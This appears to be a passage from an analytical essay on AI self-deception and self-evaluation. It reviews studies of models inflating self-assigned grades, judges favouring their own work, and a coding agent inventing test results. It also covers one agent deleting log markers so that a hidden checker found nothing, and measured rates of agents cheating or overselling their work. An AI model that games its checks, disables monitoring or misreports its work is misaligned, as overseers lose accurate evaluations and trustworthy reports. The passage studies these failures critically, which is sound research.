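Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Trivers's idea to AI, arguing that competition between AI systems may favour those that seem more benevolent than they are and believe themselves to be as benevolent as they seem. Even if people could reliably read an AI's beliefs and make sure it always reported them truthfully, asking whether it was planning anything dangerous would not reveal a dangerous plan that it sincerely believed was safe. Such a check compares what an agent says with what it believes, so it misses a falsehood that appears in both.

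One objection to Trivers is that people may not need to deceive themselves, because others are bad at spotting lies. That objection is weaker here, because the check Hendrycks imagines would catch every lie. An AI with a dangerous plan could then pass only by not believing the plan was dangerous. If developers kept only the systems that passed, they would be selecting for this false belief as well as for real safety. The false belief might also make the AI worse at carrying out its plans, which would limit how far selection could go. This is an argument about what could happen, and Hendrycks offers no experiment in which it did.

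An agent could also pass an honesty check without holding any false belief. If it had never inspected the product, it could truthfully say that it knew of no faults. The check therefore needs to cover what the agent chose not to find out as well as what it believes.

### Agents that stopped recognising their own lies

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that looks like self-deception in language models. In the experiments, pairs of models competed for contracts. In one scenario, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other needed at least $6,500, so neither could honestly offer what the client wanted. Another model, GPT-4o, chose the winner based on what the bidders said. A separate copy of GPT-4o compared each bidder's statements with that bidder's true abilities and marked the deceptions.

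Each model then "evolved" by reviewing one session of bidding and rewriting its own instructions once. Some models received no guidance, some received advice to stay honest, and others read that strict truthfulness was a disadvantage and that ethics were "secondary to victory". Ying and colleagues ran ten scenarios three times each for this part of the study.

Afterwards, the models judged whether they had been deceptive. With no guidance or with advice to be honest, they identified every deception the auditor had found (a recall of 1.00). After the advice to deceive, recall fell to 0.67 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.70 for Qwen3-Max-Preview. Precision stayed at 1.00, meaning the auditor agreed whenever a model reported that it had been deceptive.

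Ying and colleagues interpret the fall as rationalisation and self-deception. They think the models redefined their lies as legitimate tactics to resolve a conflict between winning and their safety training. In their published examples, Gemini calls a false statement a "necessary strategic move" and Kimi-K2 calls its misleading claims "bluffing". But in all of these examples the model also admits that it deceived or misled someone. The examples therefore show how models excuse deceptions that they recognise, but don't show why models missed the others.

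There are simpler explanations. A model that had just read that winning mattered more than ethics may have gone on lying when asked about its conduct. Or it may have known which statements were false but disagreed about whether a bluff counts as deception. The auditor could also have made mistakes, although it agreed well with human judges on a sample of 50 sessions. Ying and colleagues don't print the self-assessment question, so it is hard to know how much its wording mattered.

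The study doesn't show that any model held a false belief, which both Davidson's and Mele's accounts of self-deception require. A more direct test would be to ask a bidder that had promised delivery in 14 days how long the work would really take, and reward it for an accurate answer. If it said 21 days, it still knew the truth, and its denial was a lie or a dispute about words. If it said 14 and planned its work accordingly, to its own disadvantage, self-deception would be more plausible, though it might have made an honest mistake.

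Looking inside the model might help too, but research on people suggests caution. In experiments by the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, some people failed to identify a recording of their own voice while their skin reacted as if they had recognised it. Gur and Sackeim took this as evidence that these people held two contradictory beliefs. Other researchers later found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the skin response may have meant only that the voice was familiar. An internal signal that usually accompanies lying could be just as ambiguous in a model.

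For now, it is safer to interpret the results as poor self-report. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on a model to report its own misconduct, because a single rewrite of the instructions made two models that had recognised all their deceptions miss nearly a third of them.

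## What happens when language models grade their own work

A language model can grade its own answer by writing down a number. If training then rewards the model with that number, the model can increase its reward by writing a higher grade, without needing a delusion box. Africa and Ting proved that under certain conditions this always beats honest work, and then trained two small models to see whether they would learn to do it. Other researchers found that many of the models they tested were biased when judging their own work, even when a high grade earned them nothing.

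### Why the top grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting assume that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the agent can always take an action, a_w, that makes the observed reward 1 whatever state the world is in. Any task-focused action, which affects observations only by changing the state, earns at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. Their lemma is that a_w is then worth strictly more than every task-focused action, in every state.

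The proof compares two plans, again discounting later rewards by γ per step. An agent that takes a_w at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No plan can earn more, because 1 is the highest reward there is. An agent that does one step of honest work and then acts as well as it can earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The first plan is therefore ahead by at least

1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task,

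which is more than zero. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.6, manipulating throughout is worth 10, and starting with a step of honest work is worth at most 9.6. Patience doesn't help the honest agent. It can manipulate just as well later, so its honest step gains it nothing to make up for the lost reward.

When a model grades itself, it produces an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1. If its reward is g, it can get the maximum by writing g = 1 after any answer. A model that does imperfect work and grades it honestly gets a lower reward.

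The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades but not bad answers. An excellent summary with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1, so the reward favors neither good work nor bad. The model also doesn't have to blind itself. It can still read its own summary, but training changes the rule that turns the summary into a grade.

### Training on self-assigned grades

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks under three conditions. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

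| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score; the self-grade has no effect |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The self-grade |

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training algorithm made the model's output more likely if the reward was above its recent average and less likely if it was below.

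On the summarisation task, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. This inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade determined the reward, so comparing them separates overconfidence from the effect of the reward. In the Honest condition, self-grades exceeded accuracy by 0.55 even though a high grade earned nothing. Rewarding the grade widened that gap by another 0.37, some of which probably reflects worse summaries. If accuracy in the Honest condition was near the Control condition's 0.20, self-grades there averaged about 0.75, compared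 with about 0.97 in the Selfgrade condition. Grades would then have risen by about 0.22 while accuracy fell by about 0.15.

The 0.55 may also overstate how much the model overrated its summaries. Africa and Ting scored them with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so a model that gives itself 0.75 may just be using a more generous scale. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both used ROUGE.

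Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive early in training. Inflation is also limited because a grade can't exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.2.

Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting think capable models may treat good work and high grades as separate rewards that add up. But correct sums earned no reward in this condition, so it seems more likely that training left Mistral's existing skill mostly intact.

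The models were small and the tasks simple, and inflating a grade is about the simplest manipulation possible. Larger models might resist it or do it more subtly. The Honest condition also never rewarded accurate self-grading, so it shows what happens when training ignores self-grades, not how accurate they could become. Africa and Ting add that a model that better understands its situation might inflate even an unrewarded grade, because the grade could influence whether people trust or deploy it. Their experiment could not have detected this.

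### Leniency without a reward

Models may be overconfident in this way because they prefer their own writing. To test for this, researchers can ask a model to choose between its own answer and another model's, but a strong model may choose its own because that answer is better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by comparing only answers of about equal quality.

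Yang and colleagues had 20 models respond to the same 100 requests, and had two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, score every response from 0 to 10. They treated two responses as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own response, seeing every pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often the model chose its own response both times, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated response both times when neither was its own.

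Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23. Overall, eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three had no significant bias.

Models that were good at telling strong responses from weak ones were not reliably fairer. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better response at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. A model can also have a bias near zero and still judge poorly. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of −0.001, but it picked the clearly better response only 51% of the time, and its verdict nearly always changed when the order of the responses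 did.

A positive bias doesn't prove that a model recognises its own work. Yang and colleagues intended their baseline to remove general preferences, such as for a certain style. As they define it, though, it counts both responses in a pair equally, so it corrects for inconsistent judges but not for a judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), an earlier attempt to separate self-preference from quality, reports that response style and the data used in the later stages of a model's training both affect the bias.

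Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy on four models that favoured their own responses. Each model had to choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those five choices decided the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three models improved much less on average.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of style by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appeared. The model either saw the code in a new conversation, presented as a user's; saw it as its own previous turn; or wrote and rated it in a single reply. They tested ten models on several kinds of task, including fixes for real software problems, which they could check by running the software's tests.

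In a fresh conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Most of the decline came from the model giving broken fixes higher ratings.

The shift could be much larger when an action was dangerous. In one test, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in a program's comments that led models to write insecure code. Models were up to five times as likely to approve this code when it was presented as their own. In another test, an AI assistant could email confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just sent the email. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

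Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point. The code's place in the conversation mattered more, and in the coding tasks this effect was strongest when the model had in fact written the code. When another model had written the fixes, the figure stayed at 0.99 under the same arrangements. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored examples from elsewhere could therefore miss the problem. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help, but moving the work to a fresh conversation largely avoided the bias.

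When models rated the harmfulness of free-form answers they hadn't written, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the answers were presented as their own, so the effect isn't a general leniency toward anything in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, so the size of the bias in an agent's long working session is unknown.

Africa and Ting's models graded each answer right after writing it, so this bias may explain some of their overconfidence. Yang and colleagues' judges were given both responses as text to compare, not as their own earlier turns. A model that was fair in that test could still be lenient when grading its own work partway through a task. Neither bias is self-blinding, because the model can still see all of the work.

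### When the agent decides what counts as finished

All these models had a definite piece of work to judge. But an agent that has to collect every announcement in a government archive must also work out how many there are. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents which improve by revising their own skills need an existing, reliable measure of success, and often there isn't one.

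*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes experiments on an earlier version of the Forage system, in which a single agent collected items from a government archive and a historical publication and supplied its own measure of coverage. The agent reported 100% coverage when its true recall, the share of existing items that it had found, was 15.9%. In an archive of 1,000 items, this would be like finding 159 and concluding that there were no others.

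Xie calls this denominator blindness because the agent may correctly count what it found but badly underestimates the total it should divide by. It is one of Xie's four "modes of agent self-deception".

| Mode | What the agent does | What Forage does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator blindness | Takes what it found for everything that exists | A separate agent looks for the total |
| Self-serving evaluation | Writes a measure that it is bound to pass | A separate agent writes the measure |
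| Quality as completeness | Treats passing the check as finishing the job | The evaluator questions its own standard each round |
| Knowledge contamination | Records a shortcut as a lesson for later runs | Each agent's files are out of the other's reach |

In Xie's example of the second mode, an agent calculates its coverage by dividing the number of items it has collected by its estimate of the total, or by the number collected if that is larger. Coverage reaches 100% as soon as the agent has collected as many items as it estimated, so a low estimate guarantees early success.

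The fourth mode was discovered during development. Forage's evaluator had written its scoring program to a hidden file, and the agent doing the work found the file, ran it, and tailored its solution to the checks. According to the project's web page, *forage v2*, the agent declared perfect coverage two rounds later. One lesson the system recorded from the run was to include whatever the scoring program checked for, and later runs inherited this advice. Xie discarded the affected experiments and gave each agent a private directory.

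"Self-deception" is a loose name for these four cases. The agent that ran the hidden program had more information than it was supposed to and used it to game the test. Denominator blindness could be self-blinding, because each uncollected item the agent discovers lowers its coverage, which gives it a reason not to search further. But it could equally be an ordinary failure to search widely enough. Xie's figures show that the agent was wrong about the total, but not whether it would have searched harder if searching could only have raised its score.

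#### What a separate evaluator changed

In the full Forage design, one agent, the Evaluator, decides what a complete result would contain and writes a program to measure it. Another, the Planner, writes a program to collect the items. Ordinary software runs both programs, and the results go into the next round. The agents have separate conversations and cannot see each other's code. The Evaluator must set its standard before the Planner works to it, and base its estimate of the total on outside evidence, such as a website's own index of its pages.

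With this design, true recall rose from 15.9% to 98.8%. Not all of this gain can be attributed to isolation, because the full system also had a second agent searching for gaps and several rounds to fill them. A better test of isolation would give a single agent the same number of rounds and the same total computation.

A case from the second version shows more directly what an independent check can catch. Agents were compiling a list of Nvidia's desktop graphics cards, and after three rounds one run's measured coverage was 89%. The Evaluator then looked at the records and found that 88.1% of them had a date where the product name should be. The program had been counting these useless records, and the Evaluator put the real coverage at 33.9%. The Planner had collected the records, so the Evaluator had no reason to defend how it was done.

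Separate agents can still share a mistake. Nobody knows exactly how many of these graphics cards exist, because the count depends on whether variants are treated as separate products. Six runs with Claude Opus 4.6 gave totals from 265 to 303, while six with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, gave totals from 320 to 411. When Xie gave Sonnet notes from the Opus runs, its last three runs all gave 266.

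Xie presents this as evidence that the notes improved the evaluation, but agreement among runs that share notes is weak evidence that their results are right. In one of the three, the Evaluator cited the agreement with earlier runs to support its figure. Xie acknowledges that the notes may have anchored the agents to a number.

A drawback of isolation is that when the Planner produces nothing in a round, the Evaluator can't distinguish a stuck Planner from one that ran out of time partway through a promising attempt. On a hard mathematics problem, the Evaluator sometimes gave up after such a round. Xie worked alone and ran each condition six times, so the exact figures are less certain than the fact that the failures occurred.

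### A self-evaluation that helped

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which judging itself made a model behave better. The method, CoT Monitor+, applies to models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The model writes its reasoning, then a short assessment of whether that reasoning is deceptive or unsafe, and then its answer.

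To teach this, Ji and colleagues collected examples of reasoning and had GPT-4o assess each one, and people then checked and corrected the assessments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the reasoning, the assessment and a safe final answer. They tested the models on 180 scenarios that offered some reason to deceive. A response counted as deceptive if the model's reasoning agreed with the view it had expressed when asked neutrally, but its answer did not.

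| Model | Original, with reasoning | Trained without the assessments | Trained with the assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.374 | 0.246 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.272 | 0.261 | 0.156 |

The rate of deception fell by 45% for Llama and 43% for Qwen, for a reported average of 43.8%. The middle column covers models trained on the same reasoning and answers but without the assessments. By that comparison, self-evaluation accounts for nearly all of Qwen's improvement and about a quarter of Llama's. The rest of Llama's improvement came from the examples of safe behaviour.

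At this stage, the model learned to reproduce judgments that GPT-4o and human reviewers had already made. It wasn't rewarded for calling its own reasoning harmless, so it had no incentive to inflate its assessments. The 43.8% therefore doesn't contradict Africa and Ting's result, because such an incentive drove the inflation in their experiment.

#### When the assessment became part of the reward

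A second experiment by Ji and colleagues is closer to Africa and Ting's. They used reinforcement learning to train another model, Gemma-3-12B, to be helpful even when the request was harmful, which conflicted with its earlier safety training. Its instructions distinguished between an evaluation stage and real deployment, so that it could behave differently in each. In one version, only the final answer affected the reward. In another, a larger outside model also penalised deceptive reasoning. In a third, the penalty came from the self-monitor.

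With no check on its reasoning, the model reasoned deceptively more often over time, and its behaviour in the two stages differed more and more. The outside monitor reduced the visible deception, but the difference in behaviour still grew, which suggests that the model had learned to hide its intentions. With the self-monitor, deceptive reasoning became rarer and the difference in behaviour stayed smaller.

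A self-assessment did affect the reward here, so the model had something to gain from a lenient one. Two features of the design limited this. The first is the form of the reward, which was roughly

R = R_a + λ · R_s.

R_a is an outside score for the answer. R_s is 0 if the self-monitor finds no deception and negative if it does, and λ weights this penalty. A lenient self-assessment can avoid the penalty but can't raise R_a. Suppose an answer earns 0.3 and the weighted penalty is 0.2. Hiding the deception raises the reward from 0.1 to 0.3, so the model still has an incentive to hide it, but a smaller one than in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, where it could raise the reward to 1.

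Ji and colleagues also took the assessments that counted from a separate copy of the model being trained. They updated this copy only every 15 steps, specifically to stop the monitor from producing whatever labels benefited it. Between updates, the model could raise its reward only by reasoning in ways that the older copy accepted, not by grading itself more leniently.

This slows inflation without ruling it out. If the model becomes slightly more lenient between updates, the next copy inherits that leniency and the model trains against a weaker check. Training lasted only 150 steps, enough for about ten updates, which might have been too few for a gradual drift to appear. The older copy may also have blind spots that the model could learn to exploit, as it apparently did with the outside monitor.

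GPT-4o judged the results of both experiments and had also written the first draft of the assessments that taught the models to monitor themselves. The models may therefore have learned partly to avoid what GPT-4o recognises as deception. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work in adversarial settings, and that it assumes a model's internal representations are sound enough for accurate self-diagnosis.

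## Coding agents that changed their own tests and records

A coding agent can give its own work a high grade, and it can also edit the programs that run its tests and store the results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves itself by rewriting its own code. During the experiments, the system reported results for tests that had never run. When the researchers used the same system to look for a fix, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports.

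### How the system rewrites and scores itself

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change, tests the new version and records how well it does.

It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program around it that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes, but the program around it does. Each round has five steps:

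1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and its score is the share it solves.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

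Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Most of this gain is probably real. The best agent from that run also solved 28.9% of the tasks on a different benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, and a trick that worked only on SWE-bench would not have helped there.

The agents could edit the code that logs what they do, though not the part of the system that picks parents and maintains the archive. A parent studies these logs before it proposes the next feature, so a false log can mislead both the agent that wrote it and its descendants.

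### The tests that never ran

The model in these experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, normally ran a test by issuing a command. The surrounding program carried out the command and added the result to the conversation for the model to read. But when the conversation grew very long, the model sometimes wrote both the command and the result as ordinary text, so no test ran.

In one published example, the model invented a run of six database tests that all passed in a thousandth of a second. It then wrote that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database program, and that it had fixed the problem.

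The invented result stayed in the conversation with everything else the model had written. The agent later "mistakenly thought" that its changes had passed all their tests, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia.

This is the nearest thing on record to a machine misleading itself, because the agent made up evidence and then relied on it. The bidding models that Ying and colleagues studied denied some of their deceptions, but there was no evidence that they then acted on a false belief. The official who plants false diary entries has to wait a year to forget writing them, but the coding agent only had to reread its own conversation, where an invented test result looked much like a real one.

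It is much less clear that the agent had the motive self-deception requires, because the false belief gave it no obvious advantage. The benchmark scored the finished code with its own tests, so an invented pass could not raise the score. An invented pass could easily lower the score, since an agent that thinks its code works has no reason to keep looking for bugs.

A simpler explanation is that the model was continuing a familiar pattern, since it had probably learned from many examples in which a list of passing tests follows a test command. Its training may instead have rewarded reports of success, which would be closer to a motive. Comparing invented results with real ones from the same stage of the work would help to separate these explanations. If real tests failed 40% of the time and invented ones almost never did, the inventions would be biased towards success. Plain imitation would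 be more likely if both failed about equally often.

Sakana AI lists the invented tests among the cases in which the system "hacked its reward function". That description fits what happened next better.

### Two solutions, and the wrong one scored higher

Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on invented tool use and replaced its usual score with a new one. The agent's program wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A separate program then checked for those markers in the text the model itself had written. If they appeared there, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one.

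Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It could earn up to 1 point for having no invented tool use in its logs. If it had none, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so an agent that earned 2, 2 and 1 would score 1.67.

Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking program, because they had found that agents that could see the program gamed the score more often. The run lasted 150 rounds and produced two solutions that looked promising, both from lineages that had edited the logging code.

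| | Agent 96 | Agent 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, out of 2 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| What happened to the logging | An ancestor improved it, so that invented tool use was easier to detect | The agent's last change removed the markers, against instructions |
| Effect on invented tool use | Reduced it to some extent | Did not solve it |

Because the markers were gone from the log, the checking program found none in the model's text and reported that the model had invented nothing. Agent 114 reached this result after only two changes to the original code.

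The agent's motive is uncertain too. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, and the code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, so a person reading the log could tell which tools had run. The agent could have been tidying the code after losing track of its instructions, and it could not see the checking program it disabled. But it had been given the goal of reducing invented tool use and specifically instructed to leave the markers alone.

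The system would have rewarded the change either way. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, so agent 114's perfect score made it a good candidate to pass on its code. This kind of selection can spread a blinded check through a whole population even if no agent intended to blind it.

It is also hard to write a rule that would have stopped agent 114 but not agent 96. A ban on editing the logging code would have blocked both. A ban on removing text that the checking program uses might also have blocked both, since one strategy in agent 96's lineage was to delete invented tool calls from the model's output. Deleting them leaves the checking program with less to find, but it also keeps their false results out of the conversation, where they could mislead the agent. Removing the markers only leaves the program with less to find.

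People found the difference by reading the code. Sakana AI credits the archive, which keeps a traceable history of every change, and says the problem was easy to detect in this case. Reading two changes takes little time, but a reviewer would need far longer to read the dozens that led to an agent late in a long run.

### What happened in later systems

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the design so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes. They kept the evaluation procedure fixed and out of the agents' reach, and withheld the final test tasks. In their safety discussion, they treat gaming of the evaluation as a risk but describe no case like agent 114. They acknowledge that agents could still game their training scores even with the test tasks withheld.

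In one of their examples, an agent made its own failures easier to detect. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper. At one point it predicted acceptance 99% of the time and was right only 49% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. The agent had added code to its own program that tracked the balance of its verdicts and warned when one answer dominated. After the warning and a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%.

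The agents also kept notes for later versions, and these contain ordinary mistakes. One note gives version 64 an acceptance rate of 53%, while a summary gives it a *rejection* rate of 53%. Nobody gains from this error, but a later version that trusts the wrong figure would still adjust itself based on false information.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), an independent audit, gives a less reassuring picture of both systems. The audit used a language model to search the published records of five systems for changes that damage how an agent runs, evaluates, selects or records its versions. In the paper's illustration of such a change, two lines in a long and otherwise harmless edit replace the agent's real accuracy with a perfect score before the program saves it.

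The auditor found at least one such change in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of the hyperagents' rounds. The best agent at the end of a run still had an average of 3.5 such changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in the hyperagents, including some from the first ten rounds.

This seems to contradict Sakana AI, whose own review found only changes aimed at improving coding ability. Both could be right, because Wang and colleagues ignore a change's purpose and whether it helped the agent. Under their definitions, a new feature that leaves a few failures out of a log counts as tampering even if it was a careless attempt to shorten the log.

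The auditor's mistakes matter more for the exact figures. Wang and colleagues planted harmful and harmless edits in real code changes to test it. It located 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. A round can contain many edits, so wrong flags can add up. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the auditor's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of them 48% of the time.

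The true rate of false alarms is probably lower than this, because each harmless edit in the test was in the same place as a harmful one and appeared to serve the same purpose, which made it harder to judge than an ordinary edit. The same auditor flagged only 18.3% of the rounds of another system, AFlow, so it doesn't flag everything it reads. The audit is good evidence that damage to an agent's own records is common in self-improving systems, but weaker evidence that it occurs in nearly two-thirds of rounds.

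The auditor classified 30% of the problems in the Darwin Gödel Machine as recording problems and 59% of those in the hyperagents as evaluation problems. This breakdown by type is even less certain, because in the test with planted edits, the auditor both found the harmful edit and named the right part of the system only about 40% of the time.

### A model that helped debug its own evaluation

Commercial developers also let models work on the software that tests them. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, says the company used it extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

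Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could influence the systems that are supposed to measure it. It thinks the risk was not significant in this case because it considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals came from evaluations, and the model had helped debug evaluations. How much this matters depends on which evaluations it worked on. Anthropic also had other evidence, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research, which the model would have had less opportunity to affect.

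A larger gap is that both reasons concern deliberate interference. The invented tests and agent 114's missing markers each left an evaluation without information it needed, and neither required a coherent hidden goal. A model could do the same to its developer's tests through an ordinary mistake in a fix that nobody has time to check. Anthropic recognises part of this problem, warning that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

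Human engineers make such mistakes too, and later checks can catch some. In the weeks after the release, Anthropic improved its cheating-detection software and found cases in its published results that the earlier version had missed, including 11 problems on one web-research benchmark that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight. The published score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

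### How often agents do this now

Several groups have measured how often agents tamper with checks or misreport their results. The rates range from less than 1% to about 14%, and much of the difference comes from what each group counts.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works, in a way that undermines the measurement. On a version of SWE-bench, some agents passed by disabling assertion checks, which are lines of code that stop a program when something goes wrong. Hamin and Edelman counted only runs that succeeded because of this, and their count is a lower bound.

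*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, examines 8,600 working sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the team's own use of coding agents. One language model judged each session, and a second tried to argue against every serious finding. The study counts two behaviours. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is in a better state than the evidence shows. It evades monitoring when it weakens a test or review without permission. Either behaviour counts as severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

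Every model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating attempted to cheat. In its computer-security tests, AISI defines cheating as going outside the limits of the task or doing something the rules forbid, and it counts attempts whether or not they succeed. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for individual models, each based on 475 runs.

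| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Test runs that passed because the agent disabled assertion checks | At least 0.2% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions with severe evasion of monitoring | 1.9% |
| The Next Web, on AISI's tests | Runs in which the agent tried to cheat | 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 14.1% for GPT-5.4 |

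None of these figures measures how often agents blind themselves. An agent that reads a failing test and tells the user the test passed has misled the user but still has the result. Disabling a check is closer to self-blinding, because the agent also loses the warning. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, explains that the CAISI reviewers' definition covers more than breaking explicit rules and that the reviewers don't try to analyse what the model understood.

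In one session from the real-use study, as in the invented tests, an agent filled a gap in its evidence and then treated what it had written as fact. It was supposed to interview a user about a project and save the answers for other agents to treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 questions came back blank. After each one, the agent named a specific choice in its private reasoning that the user had supposedly made. It saved these choices as the user's decisions, which the other agents would have relied on. The user asked where the answers had come from.

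The real-use study warns against comparing models on its data, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. AISI's rates are easier to compare, since each is based on the same number of runs. They did not fall steadily across three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a more recent report claiming that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The worry in the article's title is reasonable, but we can't infer from a rate measured on low-stakes tasks how much a model would cheat when more was at stake.

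Cheating rates also depend on whether an agent can succeed honestly. CAISI's 0.2% comes from SWE-bench Verified, where people have checked that the problems are solvable. In an experiment that NIST describes, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no agent could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. A low rate on solvable problems may therefore be a poor predictor of what an agent will do when it is stuck.

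Asking an agent afterwards whether it did anything wrong is unreliable. The Next Web reports that most of the models in AISI's tests would not admit that they had.

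## Telling honest self-assessment from gaming

A rule forbidding an agent to suppress any information about its own work would stop the cleaning robot from blocking its own vision. But it would also forbid some of the most careful ways people judge their own work, which depend on withholding some information from the judge.

### Withholding information to protect a judgment

Physicists use blind analysis when they worry that knowing the answer would affect how they reach it. An analyst has to choose which data to keep, which corrections to apply, and when to stop looking for mistakes. People tend to keep looking while a result seems wrong and stop once it seems right, which pulls results towards what everyone expected.

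The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast the spin of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, rotates in a magnetic field. An earlier experiment had differed from theory by just over two parts in a million, and the team wanted to know whether the gap was real. People outside the team set the clock that timed the rotation to a secret frequency, which could be off by up to 25 parts in a million. The analysts could still examine every measurement and look for errors, but they couldn't tell whether their answer agreed with theory. They learned the true frequency in February 2021, after they had settled the analysis.

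In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug. Kornhauser explains in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* that telling the doctors and asking them to disregard it works less well, because people who consciously try to ignore a fact are still partly influenced by it. Some orchestras hold blind auditions for the same reason. Many journals also remove authors' names from papers sent to reviewers, so that a famous name can't make a weak argument look stronger.

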